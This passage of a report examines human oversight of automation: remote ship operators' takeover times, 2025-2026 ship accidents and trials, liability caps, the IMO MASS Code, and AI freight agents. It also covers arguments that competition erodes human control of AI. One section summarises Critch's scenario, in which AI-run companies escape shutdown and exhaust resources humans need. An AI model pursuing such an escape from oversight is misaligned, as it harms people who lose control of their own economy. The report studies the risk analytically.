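Evidence suggests that 20 seconds is very little time for an operator to take over. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) summarises two other studies. In experiments on highly automated inland vessels, Shyshova and colleagues found that operators could be expected to need more than 20 seconds even in simplified situations. A 2025 survey by Wróbel and colleagues suggests that officers on conventional merchant ships may need minutes, partly because they may have to walk to the controls. An operator already at a desk does not have to walk there, but still needs time to understand what is happening.

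*EEG Based Workload and Stress Assessment During Remote Ship Operations* (2022) measured operators' brain activity and self-reported stress. Stress changed significantly when operators had more ships and when the weather was harsh, but not when there was a risk of an accident. In a real storm, an operator with several ships in the same area would face both sources of stress at once.

A remote operator may be more useful assisting a ship's crew than replacing it. *Reframing Procedures and Teamwork for Man Overboard (MOB) Scenarios* (Bram, Costa and colleagues, 2025) examines emergencies on small passenger ferries where one crew member has to do everything. An operator ashore could take over some of that person's work, but needed a better view of what was happening on the ferry. Employing both costs more than employing either alone, so the arrangement is less attractive to an owner who wants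 a remote centre to cut costs.

### Do better alerts and safe states solve the problem?

Engineers can reply that these experiments test a bad design. If the system gives earlier warnings and can put the ship in a safe state by itself, nobody has to take over in 20 seconds. Cranes already work like this, which is largely why one person can supervise 25 of them.

*Foundation models on the bridge* applies the idea to ships. It uses an AI model that interprets images and text to recognise hazards and choose a cautious manoeuvre, which gives the operator time to understand the situation and override the model. One aim is to let an operator supervise several vessels, although the tests used only one. Such models have improved quickly since the paper appeared in December 2025, so poor hazard recognition may not be the main obstacle for long.

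A safe state is harder to define for a ship than for a crane. A ship in open water can slow down or hold its position, but stopping in a narrow channel with traffic behind it may cause a collision. Under the IMO's new code, crewless ships should have fallback arrangements for foreseeable failures, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026), which was based on a draft. They would, for example, need anchors that work remotely or automatically in an emergency. A ship that could reliably keep itself safe for several minutes would meet MARIN's condition for leaving the wheelhouse empty.

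The reply is therefore largely right about sudden takeovers, but the operator still has to be able to help when called on. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects operators who oversee several reliable ships to intervene so rarely that they lose their skills and their feel for a ship, much as Bainbridge expected of plant operators. Molloy (2025), in *The transformation of maritime operations*, criticizes designers and regulators for relying on people to catch the system's mistakes without doing enough to make that possible.

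Better automation also lets each operator supervise more ships. If a ship can run alone for 57 minutes instead of 27 and still needs 3 minutes of help, the fan-out rises from ten to 20. An operator who kept ten ships would have two or more needing help at once only about 9% of the time. With 20 ships, it would be back at 26%.

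## Who is held responsible at sea: accidents and the new code, 2025 to 2026

When an accident happens because a remote operator has too many ships to help them all in time, someone must still be held responsible. Courts have more experience with officers on conventional ships, where the automation is an autopilot, an electronic chart and a watch alarm. Prosecutors charged officers after two container ship accidents in 2025. In 2026 the IMO adopted a code that makes a human master as responsible for a ship with nobody aboard as for a crewed one.

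### The Solong and the Stena Immaculate

The Independent reported that on 10 March 2025 the Solong, a Portuguese-registered container ship, hit the American tanker Stena Immaculate about 12 miles off the Yorkshire coast. The tanker was at anchor with about 220,000 barrels of aviation fuel aboard. According to gCaptain, the collision ignited the fuel, and the fire spread to the Solong's containers. One member of the Solong's crew was never found and is presumed dead.

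The Solong's master had taken over the watch at 07:00 and was alone on the bridge. The Maritime Executive, citing MAIB's interim findings, reports that his ship struck the tanker at 09:47 at about 16 knots. Neither ship had a dedicated lookout. An officer may keep a lookout alone in daylight under certain conditions, but visibility that morning varied between a quarter of a nautical mile and two miles, a strong reason to call a second person.

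A ship doing 16 knots covers a quarter of a mile in 56 seconds and two miles in seven and a half minutes, so a lookout might or might not have seen the tanker in time. But radar works in fog, and a large anchored tanker normally shows up on it from many miles away.

The tanker's second officer had been on anchor watch since just before midnight, according to Ship Technology, which would mean he had been on duty for nearly ten hours. The tanker's operator, Crowley, replied that watch requirements are different for a ship at anchor. In any case, an anchored tanker cannot get out of the way in a few minutes, though its officer could have called the Solong by radio.

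MAIB's interim findings do not establish whether the Solong's BNWAS was on. The main source for what the steering did is the master's account. According to press reports of his trial, he said he had tried to switch from autopilot to hand steering about a mile from the tanker and must have pressed the wrong button. At 16 knots, he would have had just under four minutes before the collision. In February 2026 a jury at the Old Bailey in London convicted him of gross negligence manslaughter, and the judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

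If he did press the wrong button, the layout of the controls deserves attention, as the GPS display on the Royal Majesty did. But a badly placed button would not explain why he waited until the tanker was a mile away.

### The NCL Salten

Ten weeks later, at 05:06 on 22 May 2025, the 135-metre container ship NCL Salten ran ashore at Byneset, near Trondheim in Norway. Schuler (2025) reports in *Second Officer Charged in Containership’s Grounding Near Norwegian Home* that the ship was travelling at about 16 knots and stopped seven metres from a cabin. None of the 16 crew was hurt.

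The second officer was alone on the bridge and admitted that he had fallen asleep. A sailor had been keeping lookout but went off watch at 04:20, according to a post in *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway*, a discussion on a seafarers' forum. The sun was up by then and the weather was clear, so the sailor may have left legally. The main remaining safeguard against a sleeping officer was the bridge watch alarm (BNWAS), which was off.

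Baird Maritime reports that an eyewitness told police the ship sailed straight at the coast instead of turning, as large ships usually do there. A ship on autopilot does this if nobody changes the heading, and none of the accounts mentions a steering fault.

The captain had gone off watch at midnight without switching on the alarm and had taken its key with him. He told the court that a problem with the ship's cargo and draught had distracted him, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. He pleaded guilty and in August 2026 received a 30-day suspended sentence. The judgment, quoted in Levold's (2026) *Kapteinen på «NCL Salten» dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel*, found him inattentive but not knowingly careless or indifferent.

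The court convicted the captain of failing to switch the alarm on. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kaptein og navigatør tiltalt etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset* had earlier reported that prosecutors accused him of switching it off, which would be harder to explain as forgetfulness. The second officer denied negligence, and as of August he was likely to stand trial that autumn.

It is not obvious who should hold the alarm's key. The captain of the NCL Salten kept it away from the bridge, as MAIB seems to recommend in its criticism of other crews, but the alarm was already off, and without the key nobody could turn it on.

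His lawyer argued in court that the ship's speed might have caused it to ground even with the alarm on, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. This is plausible if the officer fell asleep only in the last few minutes, too late for the alarm to sound before the ship grounded. But if he fell asleep soon after the lookout left, the alarm would have had about half an hour to wake him or alert someone else.

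### False positions in the Red Sea

Officers can also make mistakes because their instruments are wrong. On 10 May 2025 the MSC Antonia, a container ship of about 7,000 TEU, ran aground near Jeddah in Saudi Arabia. Before the grounding, its broadcast position had been jumping around on tracking maps. Windward, a company that analyses ship-tracking data, concluded that interference with satellite positioning had probably contributed. Windward inferred this from data collected ashore, and an official investigation might find other causes.

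Interference takes two forms. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, so the receiver loses its position and should raise an alarm. Spoofing sends imitation signals, so the receiver calculates a false position and treats it as valid. The electronic chart, the autopilot's route-following mode and the ship's own broadcasts may all use that position, so the displays can all show the same error.

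A ship's broadcast position normally comes from its own receiver, so the crew of the MSC Antonia could probably see the jumps too. A jump of many miles is easy to notice because no ship moves that fast. The officer then has to work out the position from radar, landmarks or depth. These checks are harder near low reefs, which may not show on radar until the ship is close.

A false position that drifts slowly is more dangerous because it looks much like the error on the Royal Majesty. An officer who misses it in clear weather beside a steep coast has neglected an easy check, but the same mistake is much easier to excuse at night off a coast with few landmarks. A remote operator would receive the same false position and could check it only against whatever radar and camera images the ship sent.

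### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a common way of misplacing blame when an automated system fails. Elish argued that the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the system, because designers, managers and machines share that control. The operator then protects the system, much as the front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

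One of her examples was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the light in the control room showed only that the system had sent a command to close it. The operators made serious mistakes, partly because they believed the light, and many people blamed the accident on operator error.

A case is a moral crumple zone only if the person blamed had little control and somebody else had more but escaped blame. The idea is easily stretched too far, to cover anyone who gets into trouble while using a machine.

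The Solong's master does not meet the first condition. He was awake by his own account, had radar, and could have changed course or called a lookout long before he reached for the button. A jury heard his explanation and convicted him. Other people may also have contributed, for example by tolerating lone watches in poor visibility, but he would remain responsible alongside them.

The second officer of the NCL Salten is harder to judge. Staying awake was his job, and an officer who feels sleepy can call for help. But tired people are poor judges of how close they are to falling asleep. The captain had the key to the alarm, so the second officer could not turn it on and had less control than an officer with a working alarm. How much this should excuse him depends partly on how tired he was and whether he knew it.

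The captain was off duty, and possibly asleep, when the ship grounded. His lawyer told NRK that he had not been directly involved but had overall responsibility for the ship and crew (*Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim*, 2026). On that basis alone, his responsibility would have been close to nominal, but the court based its judgment on the alarm and the key, both of which he controlled completely.

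The court also looked beyond the person nearest the accident and blamed the captain, but the two men prosecutors indicted both worked aboard. DailyMare's *NCL Salten grounds again in Norway. Third incident raises structural safety questions* reports that the accident was the ship's third grounding in Norwegian waters in three years. Inspectors then found several other deficiencies and held the ship in port, according to The Maritime Executive (2025). The three groundings could have unrelated causes, but they are a good reason to examine how the company ran the ship.

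Many seafarers would say that the officers were plainly at fault, since one fell asleep on watch and another ran into a ship at anchor. The evidence largely supports that view. One can accept it and still think that imprisoning an officer who fell asleep will not keep the next tired officer awake. A criminal court has to decide whether one person fell below the required standard. Accident investigators have a different job, and under British law their reports are normally inadmissible in court cases about liability.

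Blaming people for accidents can also become an argument for more automation. Pinsent Masons reports that, after several fatal collisions in 2024, MAIB asked whether advancing technology would do better than human watchkeepers. It might, but if someone still has to supervise the technology, that person could have less control than the watchkeeper had and the same liability.

A Swedish case suggests how a court might divide responsibility between a ship and a remote centre. In July 2026 the Norwegian cargo ship Misje Verde ran down a motorboat north of Gothenburg, killing a mother and daughter. The ship had a pilot aboard, a local expert whom the law normally treats as the master's adviser. Hovland (2026) reports in *Kapteinen og losen på det norske skipet «Misje Verde» dømt* that the court convicted both the master and the pilot in September.

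The pilot had taken over the steering and navigation. According to *Pilot and master both convicted*, a summary of the judgment, the court held that this also made him responsible for keeping a lookout and avoiding other vessels. The court convicted the master too, even though he had handed over control. If other courts reason the same way, an operator ashore who steers a ship will share the blame for a collision with whoever is in command. But this was one decision by a district court, and the pilot, unlike an operator ashore, was on the bridge with the same view as the master.

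### What the owner pays

An officer convicted of a crime serves the sentence personally. Compensation for the damage comes mostly from the shipowner and its insurers, and the law usually caps it, a rule called limitation of liability. Under the international convention that applies in Britain, Norway and many other countries, the cap depends on the size of the ship that caused the damage, not on the amount of damage.

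The convention sets its limits in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit that the International Monetary Fund bases on several currencies. For damage to property, the limit is 1.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 2,000 gross tonnage, plus 604 SDR for each further ton up to 30,000. For a ship of 8,000 gross tonnage, a typical size for a small container ship, the calculation is:

1,510,000 + (6,000 × 604) = 5,134,000 SDR, or about $7 million

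If such a ship did $70 million of damage to other people's property, the claimants would share $7 million, a tenth of their losses. A separate limit for deaths and injuries is twice as high. Other rules cover oil pollution from tankers.

An owner loses the liability limit only if the claimant proves that the owner personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly and knew that such a loss would probably result. When the owner is a company, this means its senior managers. Even gross negligence by the master does not remove the limit. The owner therefore has a financial reason to blame the crew on the bridge rather than the head office, though perhaps not a strong one, because ordinary negligence in the head office would not remove the limit either.

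Defenders of the cap argue that it lets insurers cover shipping at a predictable price, and that claimants get at least that much without a long fight over fault. But the cap also weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose an extra lookout costs $50,000 a year and removes a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of doing $100 million of damage. On average the lookout prevents $100,000 of damage a year and is worth hiring. But with a $7 million cap, the lookout reduces the owner's liability by an average of only $7,000 a year. An owner under pressure to cut costs would have reason to leave the post empty, unless the law or an insurer required the lookout or the owner feared damage to its own ship.

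Customers can also bear some of the cost. Under the old rule of general average, everyone with property aboard shares the cost of saving a ship from danger. WK Webster's *Casualty Details* (2025) reports that cargo owners had to provide security for general average and salvage after the NCL Salten grounded. Even a company with one container aboard could therefore be asked to pay because an officer fell asleep.

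The cap covers owners, charterers, managers and operators, and anyone whose mistakes they are responsible for. It may not cover an independent company that supplies navigation software. If it does not, a claimant who can recover only $7 million from the owner has a good reason to sue the software company for the rest. That would counteract the moral crumple zone by drawing attention to whoever designed the system.

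### What the code expects of a master ashore

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* took effect on 1 July 2026. It is voluntary and applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions that existing rules do not adequately cover. It almost certainly would not have covered the Solong or the NCL Salten, because more advanced automation alone does not bring a ship under the code.

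The master is responsible at all times, whether aboard or ashore. Command can pass from one master to another during a voyage, but only one person can hold it at a time. The incoming master should have enough time to understand the situation before taking command.

Under the code, the master should be aboard if anyone else is. An owner who follows it therefore cannot move the master's job ashore and leave two deckhands on the ship. The owner gets most of the saving from a remote master only when no one is aboard.

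The code calls for different kinds of human control over different tasks. The navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has approved it, which puts a human in the loop. To avoid collisions, the system has to act in good time and follow the ordinary rules of the road, but the code does not require anyone to approve each manoeuvre. This is supervisory control, and the following provisions are meant to ensure that someone is actually supervising.

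| Paragraph | What the code asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7.1 | Operators can understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate" and override it | Which decisions somebody must check |
| 8.7.2 | Operators are always able and prepared to take over | How they keep in practice |
| 8.7.4 | Operators have "ample time and sufficient information" | How many seconds or minutes are ample |
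| 13.4.3 | In an emergency, dedicated operators, including the master, can take control until it is over | What happens if two ships have emergencies |
| 14.2.2 | Remote operators get no duty that they cannot carry out safely and effectively from the centre | How a flag state should test this |
| 16.5 | The override is simple, separate from the system it controls, and immediate | How the operator knows when to use it |

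Paragraph 8.7.2 is very demanding if read literally. The operator with ten ships in the earlier example could not "always" take over, because two or more ships would sometimes need help at once. Either the centre needs more people or the flag state has to interpret "always" loosely.

### One master and several ships

Each ship has only one master at a time, but none of the code's 24 chapters limits how many ships one person may command at once.

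Several provisions make it harder for one centre to operate several ships. The centre needs a separate safe manning document for each ship, plus a plan for dividing up the watches. Every flag state that issued one of those documents has to approve the plan, so a centre with ships under three flags needs three approvals. Under paragraph 6.4.2, adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the assumptions behind that approval. The master should also receive alerts from the ship at all times, so a master responsible for several ships could be woken by alerts from any of them.

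The strongest obstacle to shared command is the emergency provision. If it requires a master to remain available to each ship until that ship's emergency is over, a master with two ships could not comply when their emergencies overlapped. A cautious flag state could refuse to approve shared command for that reason. A less cautious one could accept that overlapping emergencies are unlikely, and the code gives no figure that contradicts that judgment.

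This leaves room for the competition between flag states that helped to reduce crew sizes in the 1980s. The code offers some protection, because a ship's certificate under it lapses when the ship changes flag, and the new flag state should issue another only when it is fully satisfied. But an owner who expects one register to allow a generous ratio and another to set a strict one can choose between them before building the ship.

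Regulators have good reasons for not setting a number. The number of cranes one operator can supervise varies widely between terminals, and ships differ at least as much. A limit that suited small ferries in a sheltered fjord might be dangerous for ships in the English Channel. Any number written in 2026 would also soon be out of date, and one of the code's stated aims is to avoid unintended barriers to new technology. The approval process lets a flag state examine the actual ships, waters and crew.

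### Duties without the means to carry them out

The main criticism of this approach concerns cases where the conditions are missing. Da Luz, a specialist in the law of the sea, argues in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the danger is a "capability gap", in which there will always be a master to hold responsible, but that master may lack the information, time, authority or means to intervene. This is very close to what this report means by nominal responsibility.

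International law obliges a master to help people in danger at sea. A master ashore, in charge of a ship without a crew, has the same duty but nobody aboard to lower a boat or pull people from the water. The code therefore calls for rescue equipment that works without a crew and somewhere safe to keep the people rescued. If the owner has not fitted these, even a competent and willing master will break the law at the first distress call.

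The code's designers evidently anticipated much of the criticism. The code ties responsibility to time, information and a working override, and says flag states should not accept duties that an operator cannot perform from shore. But most of these conditions are general aims that somebody has to turn into tests. "Ample time" could mean the 20 seconds that gave remote operators trouble in the experiments, or several minutes.

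A flag state could close much of this gap with the methods of those experiments. It could put real operators in charge of as many ships as the owner proposes, stage failures without warning late in a shift, and measure how long the operators take to regain control. If they needed two minutes and the ship could keep itself safe for only one, the owner would have to reduce the number of ships or improve the fallback. The code calls for tests with remote operators in realistic situations before certification, but sets no pass mark of this kind.

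The code also does not settle who is liable after an accident. As da Luz points out, it deals with operational responsibility and leaves civil and criminal liability to other law. A master on trial could argue that the owner had not provided the ample time the code calls for. A court might accept the code as evidence of good practice, but it would not have to follow the code, which is voluntary.

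Such a defence would depend on records. Under the code, logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct what the system decided and what the remote operators did, and should be kept for at least 30 days. That is better evidence than investigators had for the Royal Majesty, when they relied largely on the officers' testimony to work out what the officers had noticed. But the owner or the software supplier will probably hold the logs and may prefer to blame the operator, so investigators would need to secure the logs quickly.

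### The timetable to a mandatory code

The IMO plans to gather experience with the code before making it compulsory. Its Maritime Safety Committee was due to take up the framework for this period in December 2026. Work on the mandatory version is due to start in 2028, with adoption by July 2030 and entry into force in January 2032. Until then, each flag state decides how much of the code to apply.

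da Luz argues that counting voyages without accidents would be a poor test. The IMO should instead study failed attempts to override the system, handovers between centres and alerts that arrive from several ships at once. This is sensible, because serious accidents are rare and a few dozen ships could sail until 2030 without one even if their operators had little real control. Owners may be reluctant to report near misses, however, when the reports could lead a flag state to demand more operators.

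A collision off the English coast may provide some evidence sooner. On 19 September 2025 the Iceni Legend, which had a crew of three and was carrying people to a wind turbine, collided with the X18, an uncrewed survey vessel less than five metres long. The X18 sank. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) states that investigators considered whether the vessels could see and communicate with each other, and how the law treats uncrewed vessels. They have finished their investigation and are drafting the final report.

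## The argument that competition removes human control, 2021 to 2026

A freight company can hand its office work to software without the flag-state certificates that a crewless cargo ship needs. AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, now quote freight prices and book and reroute shipments. This kind of software is also the basis for a wider argument that competition will push companies to give up human control even if nobody wants that result.

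### AI agents in a freight office

C.H. Robinson, an American company, arranges transport for other businesses by truck, ship, train and plane. In *AI is powerful. Human expertise makes it matter* (2026), its chief executive, Dave Bozeman, says the company arranges 37 million shipments a year.

An order emailed to C.H. Robinson used to wait up to four hours for an employee, who then needed about seven minutes to type in the details of each load, or more than two hours for an email with 20 loads. According to C.H. Robinson (2024), its software enters all 20 in 90 seconds. The company had counted more than 3 million automated tasks by 2025.

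By March 2026, C.H. Robinson had hundreds of agents and another program to coordinate them. According to C.H. Robinson (2026), their tasks include pricing, finding carriers, tracking freight, invoicing and making appointments at 42,000 locations. C.H. Robinson (2026) announced in January that when a truck fails to collect a load, agents trace it and work out how to keep the freight moving.

C.H. Robinson's employees used to answer about 60% of customers' requests for a price, and an answer could take up to 20 minutes. An AI agent now answers all of them in 31 seconds, according to Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026). The company later automated quotes for ocean shipments, which used to take up to three days and now take two or three minutes, according to ITLN's *C.H. Robinson deploys AI agents to accelerate global freight routing* (2026). The new system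 had produced more than 80,000 quotes by October.

These figures come from the company, but there is little reason to doubt them because response times are easy to measure. The evidence that agents improve deliveries is weaker. C.H. Robinson found that truckloads reached the market 11% faster on average when agents handled the orders and appointments. If people kept the difficult shipments for themselves, the agents' shipments would have been faster anyway.

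Bozeman says some problems still need human judgment, such as a tariff change, a port closure, a loss of capacity, or a sudden doubling of a customer's freight. In an interview reported in Brady's *C.H. Robinson’s CEO is running his AI transformation on Lean principles* (2026), he said that "we will never get away from the human in the loop".

A month earlier, his company had announced that its software was "autonomously handling" 92% of shipments for customers who hand over their whole transport operation. Air Freight News' *C.H. Robinson unveils world's first AI tech* (2026) explains that this covers everything from receiving the order to paying the carrier, including exceptions. Nobody is in the loop for those shipments in the sense defined earlier, and people at most supervise the software.

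The two statements are compatible if agents deal with missed trucks and people deal with closed ports. Bozeman does not explain which disruptions are left to people, and that may be changing. The head of the division that serves these customers said the division had depended on talented people to intervene during disruptions, and that the company had changed this by "encoding expertise in the technology itself".

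The change may also be hard to reverse. Bozeman told Brady that agents had taken over tracking, scheduling and quoting from hundreds of people, who moved to other work, and that the company does not refill those jobs.

### When approval becomes the slowest step

Suppose two freight companies use the same software, which produces a quote in 31 seconds. One sends the price straight to the customer. The other has an employee approve it first, and the quote waits 20 minutes for that employee. That wait accounts for about 97% of the total time, so faster software would barely help. To catch up, the second company has to hire more approvers or check fewer quotes.

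For a while, a company could hire enough people to approve its software's quotes. In October 2024, C.H. Robinson's software was answering 2,600 emailed price requests a day. At two minutes each, checking them all would take 87 hours a day, or about eleven people working eight-hour days. Ten times as many quotes would need about 110 people, while the software would need only more computing power.

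How much the delay matters depends on what rivals do. A company that added a one-hour human check to a three-minute ocean quote would keep nearly 99% of the time saved over a three-day quote, and would still be much faster than rivals that quote by hand. The check becomes a handicap only when rivals have the same software and have dropped their own checks. Even then, an hour matters little for a container that will spend weeks at sea, unless the customer books the first acceptable offer.

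Rivals are getting similar software. Journal of Commerce (2025) reported that the logistics technology companies project44 and FourKites had built sets of AI agents. WiseTech Global, whose freight software is the most widely used among global forwarders, was building its own, and Maersk had launched an AI customs tool.

Tirschwell predicts in *What AI will and won't do* (2026) that shipping companies slow to cut costs with AI "will get squeezed". But he also says that freight forwarders quickly match each other's advances, and that competition makes container lines pass savings on to customers. If he is right, a company must automate to stay competitive but earns little extra from it.

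He cites an estimate by Siddharth Vijay, whose company builds such agents, that a container line could automate 40% of its customer service. With 5,000 staff costing $30,000 each, the line would save $60 million a year, or $6 per TEU if it carried 10 million TEU. This is more than a smaller crew saved on the largest ships in the earlier example, and it requires no new cranes.

A company can also approve only the largest quotes, or check a sample of quotes after sending them. Both methods give up some control but avoid most of the delay. The bottleneck therefore pressures a company to check less, but does not force it to stop checking.

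### From falling behind to losing control

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described an extreme case of this pressure. In his story, software that advises managers becomes good enough to replace them. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. The most automated companies negotiate faster than those that wait for people, and they begin to trade mainly with each other. Eventually they form a "production web" that can run without anyone outside it.

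The web makes goods so cheap and plentiful that nobody can easily prove harm in court. Even the companies' boards cannot tell whether the companies still serve people. By the time everyone agrees that they no longer do, people depend on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies then use up resources that humans need and machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water, until humans die out.

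Critch tells three versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, managers lose their jobs first, and in another, engineers do. In the third, banks automate to keep up and governments demand more reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. Critch argues that competition drives the process whoever takes each step, so correcting one company or one AI system would not stop it. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If you distract one person, the others keep going and that person hurries to rejoin them.

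The story shows how the steps could fit together, but not that each would happen. Much depends on Critch's assumption that less automated companies fall behind early on. He acknowledges that competition has sometimes raised safety standards, and that its effects probably vary by industry.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give several reasons why competition would reduce human control. They expect AI to make faster and better decisions about investment and supply chains, so companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a "significant competitive disadvantage". A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also involves taxes and safety rules that have few equivalents for AI. And once people expect a job to disappear, fewer of them train for it, which makes companies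 more dependent on AI.

They also explain why the loss of control could spread beyond companies. Economies have served people fairly well partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. Workers can strike when employers need them, and consumers with wages can shop elsewhere. If AI did most of the work, people would lose much of that influence, and the companies that gained from AI could use their money to weaken the laws that restrain them.

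Dockworkers can bargain over automation because terminal operators cannot load ships without them, but an operator that needed no workers could ignore a strike.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, apply similar reasoning to governments. No authority stands above states, so each tries to protect itself by becoming stronger, and AI that does the work of skilled people could make a state much stronger. They list the erosion of control as a danger separate from AI agents that escape. They do not think voluntary pauses by industry can change this competition. Instead, they propose deterrence, in which a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

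Deterrence might restrain a race to build the most powerful AI. It would not stop a shipping line from removing a human check, because no government is likely to sabotage a booking system over that. The deterrence argument does raise a problem for regulation, though, because it concerns states, and a government can bind the companies within its borders more easily than it can bind other governments.

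### What the economic models assume and derive

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask why companies would automate so much that they hurt themselves. They model an industry of identical companies, each choosing what share of its tasks to automate. Automating a task saves the wage minus the cost of the AI, but each further task is harder to integrate. Workers who lose their jobs replace only part of their income, so they buy less of what the industry sells. All the companies share the lost sales equally.

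Let *s* be the saving on each automated task, *ℓ* the sales the industry loses for each one, and *k* the rate at which integration gets harder. Between the extremes of automating nothing and automating everything, the model gives:

share each company automates = (*s* − *ℓ*/N) / *k*

share that would be best for all the companies together = (*s* − *ℓ*) / *k*

The difference arises because each company gets the whole saving but suffers only 1/N of the lost sales. The paper's illustrative values are equivalent to a wage of $100 and AI that costs $30, so *s* is $70. Workers spend half their income on the industry's products and replace 30% of their lost wages, so *ℓ* is 0.5 × 0.7 × $100, or $35. If *k* is also set at $100, the results are:

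| Companies in the industry | Share of tasks each automates | Best share for all the companies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 2 | 52.5% | 35% |
| 10 | 66.5% | 35% |
| Very many | 70% | 35% |

A company's best choice does not depend on what its rivals do, so it over-automates even if everyone foresees the result. Retraining workers or giving them shares in the company reduces over-automation but does not eliminate it. A universal basic income and taxes on capital income do not change the incentive to automate. Voluntary agreements fail because each company gains by breaking them. The remedy that works is a tax on each automated task equal to the sales that rivals lose, which is $31.50 with ten companies.

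The conclusion about voluntary agreements depends partly on the assumption that companies choose only once. Real companies compete year after year and can retaliate against one that breaks an agreement. The shipping conferences relied on such continuing relationships.

The model also fits the whole economy better than it fits shipping. When a booking clerk loses a job, demand for sea freight barely falls, because the clerk spent hardly any income on it. If *ℓ* is close to zero, the gap nearly disappears. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model the loss of customers rather than of oversight, so the part of their work that is useful for human control is the mismatch between who gets the saving and who bears the loss.

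Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare the cost of automating a task, which falls as computing gets cheaper, with the cost of verifying the result, which depends on human time. Suppose an AI agent plans a shipment's route for five cents and a person spends ten minutes checking it, at a cost of $6. If the agent's cost falls by 90%, the total falls only from $6.05 to about $6.01. Nearly all the remaining saving would come from skipping the check.

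They call the dangerous combination the "Runaway Risk Zone", where automating is cheap and verifying costs too much. A wrong freight quote is outside it, because the error usually shows up when somebody compares the quote with the bill. Cargo declarations are closer to it. An agent could fill in thousands of them at almost no cost, but the only sure way to check one is to open the container. (That was true of forms filled in by people too, but people filled them in more slowly.)

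Catalini and colleagues expect human oversight to weaken because companies that automate junior work stop training the people who would become experienced checkers, and because senior staff supply the knowledge used to train their replacements. Air Freight News describes something close to the second process at C.H. Robinson, which built its AI partly by recording what its experienced freight staff know. If companies use one AI system to check another instead, both may miss the same errors.

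They do not conclude that human control must disappear. They argue that as the work itself gets cheap, a company can earn more by verifying results and accepting liability for them. This is a prediction about what customers and insurers will pay for, and much of the case against the production web depends on it.

### Checkers who lose the skill to check

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a company can lose control even if it keeps the human check. An AI agent produces plans, messages and results faster than a person can read them, and it keeps asking for permission. People get tired of approving and stop paying attention. They also lose the skills they need to recognise mistakes, as Bainbridge expected of plant operators.

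One of the studies it cites found that experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Freight staff may do better, because an employee who spends all day on difficult exceptions gets more practice than one who approves routine steps, at least until the agents take over the exceptions too.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses in the software, staff rotation, training to recognise fatigue, and ways to maintain people's skills. All of these take time or money, so a company competing on speed and price has some reason to avoid them.

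More reliable software may make the problem worse. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a 2025 result by Bastani and Cachon that motivating people to oversee AI well becomes prohibitively expensive as the AI becomes more reliable. One likely reason is that when a checker finds nothing, the employer can hardly tell whether the checker was careful.

### When a company drops oversight

A simple condition brings these arguments together. A company that cares only about its average profit drops human oversight when:

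saved cost + business gained > added accident risk × loss × share of the loss it bears

Suppose removing a human check saves a company $2 million a year and, by letting it respond faster, wins it another $1 million a year in profit from rivals, but adds a 1% yearly chance of an accident that causes a $500 million loss. The expected loss is $5 million a year. The company drops the check if it bears only 40% of that loss, or $2 million, because the $3 million benefit is larger, but keeps it if it bears the full $5 million.

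Without competition, the company would save $2 million but win no business from rivals. Comparing the two cases shows when competition makes the difference:

| Share of the loss the company bears | Expected yearly cost to the company | Without competition | With competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1 million | Drops the check | Drops the check |
| 40% | $2 million | Breaks even | Drops the check |
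| 50% | $2.5 million | Keeps the check | Drops the check |
| 100% | $5 million | Keeps the check | Keeps the check |

Competition affects whether a company keeps a human check only if the company bears between 40% and 60% of the loss. Below that range, even a monopolist would drop the check, and above it, even a company under competitive pressure would keep it. So if a human check disappears from a competitive industry, that does not prove competition removed it. The company may have dropped the check because others would bear most of the damage.

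In the 40% case, the company comes out $1 million a year ahead, but the business it gained came from rivals, and other people bear $3 million a year in expected losses. In total, the decision saves $2 million a year and creates $5 million in expected losses. If every rival then drops its own check, no company wins business from the others. Each saves $2 million and bears $2 million in expected losses, so none is better off than at the start. This is the same trap as in the layoff model, with accidents in place of lost sales.

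A company can easily end up bearing only 40% of a loss. One worth $200 million, for example, can pay no more than that towards a $500 million loss before it goes bankrupt. The legal cap on shipowners' liability can reduce their share much further.

The condition also assumes that the company knows the added risk and cares about it for as long as it lasts. An added risk of 1% a year means one extra accident a century on average. A manager who drops the check and leaves after five years has a 95% chance of seeing no extra accident, and may conclude that the check was useless.

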